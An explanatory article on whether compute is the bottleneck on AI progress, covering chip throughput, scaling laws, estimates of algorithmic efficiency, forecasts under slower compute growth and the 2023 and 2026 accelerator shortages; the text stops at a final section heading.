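# Is computing power the bottleneck on AI progress, and when does it stop being one?

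## What does it mean for computing power to be the bottleneck on AI?

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute", comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers use the chips to build AI models and then to run them for customers. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this equipment, and many buyers still say they have too little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

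Chips may well set the pace of AI as a whole, and having plenty of them may well speed it up. But people who call compute "the bottleneck" mean several different things, and a fact that supports one meaning can be irrelevant to another. For instance, a customer who hits a usage limit on a chatbot learns very little about whether more chips would produce a better chatbot next year.

### What the chips do

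Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers together and adding up the results. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are chips built for it. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's chip as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory, usually called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

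Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick for other chips, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, but it seldom gets near that. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that any computation is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast data can move, and how much data the memory can hold. By the figures that Lockwood lists, Nvidia's newer Rubin chip can do 50 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, while its memory delivers 22 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to do more than 2,000 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

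Some arithmetic shows why AI takes so many of these chips. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number picked for the example. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that ordinary training achieves somewhere between 15% and 35% of a chip's peak speed. At 30%, one H100 would need

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ seconds,

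which is more than 10,000 years. Forty thousand of them would finish in about fourteen weeks. At $2 for an hour of one chip's time, inside the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use, the bill comes to nearly $190 million.

### Training, inference and experiments

That sum covers training, the computation that fits a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to data or feedback. Running the trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute. How much it takes depends on how many tokens, or small chunks of text, customers send and receive. In *What is the AI compute crunch*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American, Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on compute at a RAND centre, says that as a rule of thumb, if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

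Outsiders tend to forget that AI developers also need compute for experiments. Before a developer commits tens of thousands of chips to one run, its researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that under 10% of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate about 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than operations, and the split in operations could be different because chips are idle more during experiments than during a final run. Still, shares this small are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lab does one giant training run after another.

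All of this draws largely on one pool. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (The pool has some walls in it. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run these developers' models on their own machines, and the developers may have no power to move that capacity to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out.)

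When a lab turns customers away, it is partly because the lab has chosen to keep chips for its researchers. Heim suggests framing this as a tradeoff between compute for research and compute for serving customers, rather than between training and inference.

### A test for a bottleneck

An input is a bottleneck if more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would add little. We can test whether an input is the bottleneck by increasing it by 10%, holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much output rises. If 10% more chips raises output by close to 10%, chips are the bottleneck, but if output rises by only 1%, something else is.

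This test measures what economists call the elasticity of output with respect to an input, which is the percentage change in output that follows from a 1% change in that input when the other inputs are held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole account of AI progress from these elasticities. If output is proportional to an input raised to the power *a*, the elasticity is *a*. With *a* = 0.9, 10% more of the input yields about 9% more output, and with *a* = 0.1 it yields about 1% more.

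The clearest case is a hypothetical lab that makes models to a fixed recipe. The quantities below are invented, and the last two columns give the number of models a year that each input would allow.

| Input | One model takes | The lab has, each year | Models allowed | After the lab doubles its chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 for a year | 20,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Power | 15 megawatts | 45 megawatts | 3 | 3 |
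| Fresh text | 5 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 4 | 4 |
| Staff time | 100 person-years | 500 person-years | 5 | 5 |
| Actual output | | | 2 | 3 |

At first, chips meet the test. With 10% more chips, the lab would produce 2.2 models a year instead of 2, while 10% more of any other input would add nothing. The lab then doubles its chips from 20,000 to 40,000, but output rises only by half, to three models a year, because there is only enough electricity to run 30,000 chips. Another chip would add nothing until someone builds a substation to supply more power.

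Suppose the lab doubles its power as well. Output rises to four, where chips and text both limit it. Adding 10% more chips or 10% more text does nothing, but adding 10% more of both raises output by 10%. Anyone who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey question for research managers at AI companies that would help avoid this mistake: how much more progress would you make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both? A manager who gives nearly the same answer for compute alone as for both is describing a compute bottleneck. One who expects little from either alone but a great deal from both is describing two inputs that have to grow together.

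Researchers can find ways to get by with fewer chips, up to a point, so compute can be a bottleneck to varying degrees. Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold AI research back: human labour, data, and compute for each of training, experiments and inference. They also estimate each input's output elasticity, the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more of that input. If doubling every input doubles research effort, and the lab divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research effort, this elasticity equals the input's share of the budget. Under these assumptions, a lab that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute should get between 6% and 7% more research effort from 10% more compute.

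The share of a lab's budget that goes to chips understates how much compute matters if the lab cannot buy all the chips it wants. The lab then spends less on chips than it would like, and an additional chip would be worth more to it than the chip's price.

### Shortage and constraint

People often confuse three claims about chips. The first is that there is a shortage, meaning buyers cannot get as many chips as they want at the going price. The second is that chips are a constraint, meaning more of them would speed up progress. The third and strongest is that chips are the only constraint, meaning nothing else would speed up progress.

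Chips can limit a lab even when there is no shortage of them. A lab with $100 million to spend on chip time at $2 an hour can buy 50 million hours. The seller would provide more, but the lab stops there because it has run out of money or doubts that another hour would earn back the $2. If the lab got another 5 million hours free, it would train and test more. Something like this seems to be happening alongside the real queues for chips. *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its Nvidia chips. Anthropic could get those chips because it was willing to pay for them, but it may still not have enough.

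The example also shows that calling something a constraint is a weak claim. Practically every input that a company pays for, including researchers and electricity, is a constraint in this sense, so what matters is the size of the effect.

A lab can also be short of chips without being constrained by the shortage. The imaginary lab with 10,000 unpowered accelerators might stay on a waiting list for more, in case its electricity arrives before they do. It could truthfully report that it can't get the chips it ordered, but getting them tomorrow would not change its output.

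It is hard to believe that chips are the only constraint on any actual developer, as they are in the top row of the table at the start. A lab that believed chips were its only constraint would stop hiring, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading labs, not all of them researchers, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

### Levels and growth, companies and the world

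A "bottleneck" can limit how capable AI systems are or how fast they improve, and the 10% test by itself addresses only how capable they are. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a lab adds 10% about every 25 days, so a one-time addition of 10% more chips would put it about 25 days ahead without changing its growth rate.

The distinction matters most if growth in the supply of compute slows. Developers have mostly found that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one (a scaling law), so slower growth in compute should mean slower growth in capability, though capability need not stop growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that progress could continue through a possible slowdown around 2029, because even flat spending would add chips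 to the stock for years, the chips would improve, and companies could still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

People also confuse the slowest-growing input with the scarcest one. A Stanford course page offers a calculator that sets the growth of usable compute equal to the lowest growth rate among chips, memory, energy and networks. Its makers call it a toy. The scarcest input does limit the total, but an input with slack can grow more slowly than the others for some time before it becomes the bottleneck. In the table above, chips allow two models and power allows three. If chips grow by 50% a year and power by only 20%, chips remain the bottleneck for nearly two years.

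A limit on one company's compute is different from a limit on the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A lab with such a small share can get more by outbidding other buyers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, initially for $1.25 billion a month once the capacity was fully available, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the first of those sites has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal considerably eased Anthropic's limit without increasing the world's supply of chips.

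AI labs can't increase their share of the world's compute indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case where the two largest buyers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's total.

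### Signs to look for

Nobody can run the 10% test on the whole industry, so the evidence has to be indirect. One sign of a bottleneck is a price well above the cost of production, because whoever controls the scarcest part of a supply chain can charge the most for it. Nvidia's very large margins are consistent with this, but they could also reflect a lack of serious rivals, which would let Nvidia charge high prices even if every customer had all the chips it could use. A rise in the rent for an old chip while better ones are coming out is harder to explain by market power.

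Queues and rationing are another sign, but they need careful interpretation because sellers choose whether to use them. Heim thinks AI companies would rather limit usage, so that everybody gets some, than raise prices. Companies that sell flat monthly subscriptions also have to cap usage at some point even when chips are plentiful, because a customer who uses the model ten times as much pays the same $20 but costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Caps on customers who pay for each token would be stronger evidence, as would cloud companies turning away labs that offer the full price.

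The clearest sign that chips are the bottleneck is that other inputs sit idle: researchers wait for machine time, and data halls with a live power supply have empty racks. If accelerators are left in crates because there isn't enough electricity to run them, power has become the bottleneck instead. Low utilisation doesn't reliably show that chips are plentiful, because a chip running at 30% of its peak speed may be in use around the clock, with its arithmetic units idle until data arrives from its memory.

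## How much of AI's progress comes from more computing power?

AI models have improved as developers trained them with more compute, but researchers improved their methods and data over the same years. We have to separate these causes to estimate what more chips would do. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, isolate the effect of compute fairly well. The effect of better methods is harder to isolate because some of the best ones barely help small models but help large ones enormously.

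### From the "bitter lesson" to scaling laws

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the general argument for computing power in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and simpler methods that could use more computing power kept overtaking those programs. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same thing later happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay argued from history and gave no equation for predicting how much a lab would gain from twice as many chips.

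For "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. (If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*.) Loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew. The researchers concluded that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text.

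That advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, outperformed a model four times its size that took about the same compute to train. Later studies, summarised in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), attributed Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out some of the parameters, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

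Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from using a finite model and finite data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the same results in 2024 and got somewhat different numbers, including a floor of about 1.82, but the curve has the same shape.

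Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Patel and Han still count compute this way in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

### What ten times the compute buys

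Training Chinchilla took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The table starts there and multiplies compute by ten at each step, with parameters and tokens each growing by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The costs assume $2 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Cost | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $1.1 million | 1.937 | |
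| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | $11 million | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | $110 million | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | $1.1 billion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

The first step costs an extra $10 million and lowers the loss by 0.072, while the last costs an extra $1 billion and lowers it by half as much. A thousandfold increase in compute raises the geometric average of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to 17%.

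Small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that a model's horizon grows with its training compute raised to the power 0.454 when methods stay the same. Ten times the compute would then nearly triple the horizon. Returns still diminish, since doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

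The formula covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pre-training with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this stage remain largely unpublished. Developers also depart from Chinchilla's proportions on purpose. Patel and Han say that frontier models may train on up to 100 times more data for their size than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained.

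### The growth of training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, compute grows tenfold, which is one step in the table, about every 17 months.

Some of that growth came from running the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. Developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends they will reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power used in training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the runs get longer or use a larger share of the chips,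 and neither can continue indefinitely.

The best models don't always come from the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, a generally weaker model released six months earlier. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

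Reinforcement learning explains part of this. OpenAI had found that it could train models to reason through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. A developer that finds a saving of that size can skip a row of the table.

GPT-5 is some evidence against the view that progress follows the size of the training run, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that progress follows compute. OpenAI's total compute at least tripled the year it released GPT-5, and final training runs had taken under 10% of its research spending the year before.

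Nobody outside the labs seems to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. In July 2026 the largest run in Epoch AI's records was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would by then have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the labs have trained such models without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, or growth has slowed. One commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses, based on server memory, that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for any one token. But without the number of training tokens, we can't use 6*ND* to estimate training compute from that guess.

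### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If last year's method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and this year's needs a quarter of that, methods have become four times as efficient. A lab's "effective compute" is the compute it uses multiplied by this efficiency.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold by 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pre-training became about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to roughly 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

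Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho and other colleagues placed many benchmarks on a common scale and got about 6× a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, got a median of 16×, and his overall guess was 20×.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error of published models | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
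| Ho and colleagues (December 2025) | Scores across many benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Scher (December 2025) | Compute needed to reach a fixed capability | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | METR's time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |

These ranges are wide because researchers have few models to work with. Scher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. This method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

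Ho and Besiroglu's team instead fitted a statistical model in which performance depends on compute, data and the date. In this model, every lab has equally good methods at any given time. But the labs with the most compute may well also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower, and Ho himself calls the criticism potentially devastating.

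The studies also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the later ones include some of the gains from the training that follows. Small models trained on a large model's output also look remarkably efficient, because researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, argues that three well-known figures of 3× to 4× a year agree by coincidence, because two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model. Ho's best guess, counting all training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

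If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. Because these rates multiply, each one's share of the growth depends on its logarithm, so compute contributes ln 5 ÷ ln 15, or 59%. If methods improve 10× a year, compute's share falls to 41%. Based on these figures, compute accounts for about half of the progress, but this estimate is very uncertain.

### Better data and better algorithms

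"Algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for what these studies measure, because the saving in computing power can come from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it has, and describes progress from 2022 to 2024 as largely a matter of scaling up models and data.

Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped, so using the newest data and the newest recipe together reduced the compute needed 15-fold (about 1.57-fold a year) rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would suggest.

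Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models themselves hardly mattered. Much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and a test on tiny models can't measure its value. Careful selection of data may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text. The supply of text to select from is also limited, which a later section covers.

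### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000× gain came from. They trained a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, cut it by a factor of 7.9.

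They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the gap between them widened with size. An LSTM needed about 8 times the compute of a Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times to reach a harder one. Removing the improvements researchers made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed how it scaled.

If these trends are extended to about 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget in 2023, the move to Transformers saves 352×, switching from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's saves another 3.7×, and everything else saves 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, and the 22,000× is 6.5 times larger than that. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions may save only about 20×. On a log scale, 20× is 37% of the way to 3,360×, so by these figures nearly two thirds of the gain appeared only because training budgets grew.

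These estimates are uncertain, partly because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho describes as heroic. Researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and almost no time tuning large LSTMs, so LSTMs may be better than they look. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Still, the widening gap appears directly in the measurements. A single invention whose value grows with scale would help explain how methods could seem to improve several times over every year while the designs changed so little.

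It also makes the rate of progress depend on the model used for comparison. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Some of the gains needed both better algorithms and more compute. Attributing all of these gains to compute raises its share of the growth in effective compute from 59% to about 85%, which overstates its contribution. A lab with a 2023 budget that knew only LSTMs would have wasted most of the money, and a lab with Transformers but a tiny budget would have gained little from them. Any division of the credit is therefore partly arbitrary. A more useful question is what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

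### A forecast for slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to answer this. Their time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of methods and *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That ratio can stay constant only if *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. The efficiency of methods therefore settles into a growth rate proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

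The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, as the old trend implied. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

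The lengths of these delays are more informative than the dates, which extend a trend from 2019 to 2025 in which horizons doubled every seven months. METR has since reported faster growth. If compute growth did not speed up to match, that is also a problem for the model, which keeps horizons and compute in a constant ratio. The delays could also start later, since the model includes no lag between buying chips and releasing better AI systems. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that AI progress might slow two or three years after compute does.

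Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model against two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Horizon rose at a similar rate in both families as compute increased by about four orders of magnitude. The rise flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and allowing for this in the forecast lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Most of the horizons in this check are inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's tests of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

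### Would methods keep improving without more compute?

The check on Llama and Qwen doesn't test the equation for methods, because it holds methods fixed. The historical record doesn't settle whether better methods came from compute or from researchers. Compute, staff and time horizons all grew at steady exponential rates, so models based on either explanation fit about equally well.

The predicted slowdown depends heavily on this equation. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95, so methods contribute nearly as much to the growth in horizons as training compute does. If the growth rate of compute halved but methods kept improving at their old pace, horizons would grow about 26% more slowly, compared with 50% in the main model. Adding a growing number of human researchers to the equation reduces the 50% only to 45%. In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring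 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues took a milder view than either version of the model, expecting limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

Methods probably depend partly on compute, because researchers have to test ideas at scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A later section covers how far better research can replace those tests. Gundlach's results also suggest that a lab may have a method that would help only in a training run larger than any it can afford.

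Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of methods or by training compute again, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality of methods from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving methods further has no effect until the lab gets more compute.

But they also offer a different explanation for why the best methods have favoured large scale. Labs expected to have far more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that would use it well than for any others. If compute stopped growing, researchers would start looking for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, though nobody knows how many of these there are.

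Patel and Han's experiment measured gains of about 1.57× a year at a fixed size of training run. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team got a similar figure for small runs, about 1.5× a year. If frontier labs could keep up that rate with no growth in training compute, effective compute would grow by about 1.5× a year instead of 15×, which is roughly 15% of the former rate of progress on a log scale. This estimate may be too low, because neither study covers the reinforcement learning behind many of the recent gains, or too high, because the researchers who found the improvements these studies measured had more compute for experiments every year.

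## Is there a shortage of accelerators now, and what does it hold back?

AI companies ran short of accelerators in 2023 and again in 2026. The first shortage gave way to a buyers' market within about a year. The second was still going on in December 2026, although chips had become easier to get in part of the market.

### The shortage of 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman told the US Senate, "We're so short on GPUs, the less people that use the tool, the better." That summer, CNN (2023) reported, Microsoft for the first time listed GPU availability as a risk to investors. Analysts expected the shortage to last at least another year, and some in the industry thought it could last two to three.

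Rents for accelerators were very high. Nvidia charged $36,999 a month for a server of eight H100s on its own cloud service, or about $6.30 an hour per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. An index kept by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, fell from $6.62 an hour for an H100 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu prices*.

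From mid-2024 until the third quarter of 2025, "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, competed hard for customers, who could bargain for very good terms, according to gu-log's *NVIDIA GPU Rental Prices Are Rising Again* (2026). Amazon cut its H100 prices by as much as 45% during this period. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data sells price data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people asked her why anyone needed a price index when compute would just keep getting cheaper.

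Some of the fall would have happened without any change in scarcity, because Nvidia released better chips in those years and an old chip is worth less once a new one can do the same work more cheaply. But customers' use of AI was growing quickly the whole time, so supply must have grown faster for a while. A shortage of chips can evidently end without a slump in demand.

### Rationing in the spring of 2026

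The demand in 2026 came largely from agents, AI tools that carry out whole tasks on their own, such as writing a program, and use far more tokens than a chatbot does. Traffic on OpenAI's API, through which businesses build its models into their own software, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report of April 2026. By OpenAI's own figures its compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would have less than doubled over those months. (The comparison is rough, because a token from a small model takes much less compute than a token from a large one.)

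Anthropic's customers had the most visible trouble. Its API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99% that software companies typically promise, it would have been down for 13 minutes. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, moved its agent product to an OpenAI model because of the outages, even though he thought Anthropic's was better. In late March Anthropic also began to limit how many tokens customers could use on weekday mornings, Pacific time.

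OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. The coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, and GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant Copilot on 10 April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026).

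Not all of this shows a shortage. Outages can come from software faults, especially at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Flat-rate subscriptions need usage caps even when there is no shortage, and agents made the heaviest users much more expensive to serve. In April, OpenAI switched from charging businesses by the message to charging them by the token for Codex, its coding tool, but that would also make sense without a shortage.

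Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is better evidence. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It raised its usage limits in the same announcement, as The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reported. It doubled how much subscribers could use its coding tool in any five-hour period and removed peak-hour restrictions for individual subscribers. On the API, the lowest tier of customers could send Opus models 500,000 tokens a minute, up from 30,000, and the highest tier could receive 800,000, up from 400,000.

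API customers pay per token, so Anthropic had been turning away paid work by limiting their use. It relaxed the limits once it had secured more chips. This is as close as the industry has come to running the 10% test from the first section. Here the output was how much AI customers could use, so the lease doesn't show how quickly more chips would improve the models.

Companies willing to pay for chips couldn't always get them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for computing capacity earlier in 2026, and Meta debated the request but turned it down for the time being, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Nobody has disclosed what Anthropic offered to pay. Meta also competes with Anthropic, so it might have refused even if it had spare chips.

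### Contracts that shut out small buyers

Sellers of computing power also rationed it by tightening their contract terms. In late 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. By mid-2026 only a few neoclouds still rented chips for a single year, and some of those asked for full payment in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026). By October 2026 cloud companies often asked for as much as 30% of a multi-year contract up front, and some startups had to find a guarantor.

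These terms hurt small developers far more than the hourly price does. In 2025, a startup backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. At $2.35 an hour, a typical H100 price from the following spring, the run would have cost about $410,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $7.4 million, and a 30% deposit would be $2.2 million, more than five times the cost of the run. Y Combinator opened a shared cluster for its startups in July 2026.

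Long contracts can also make a shortage look worse than it is. Hindustan Times reported in October that some companies were signing up for more capacity than they needed in case they could not get it later, and that some startups that had overestimated demand for their products were already reselling their unused capacity. If buyers order extra chips because they fear a shortage, the queue gets longer even though nobody has more work to run, and it can shrink quickly once they stop worrying.

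Sellers' announcements are just as unreliable, but they overstate supply. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that companies had cancelled many announced data centres and built others much smaller than planned. Arcee, which develops open models, lost a deal that would have provided both money and compute when its partner's data centre ran late.

### What rental prices show

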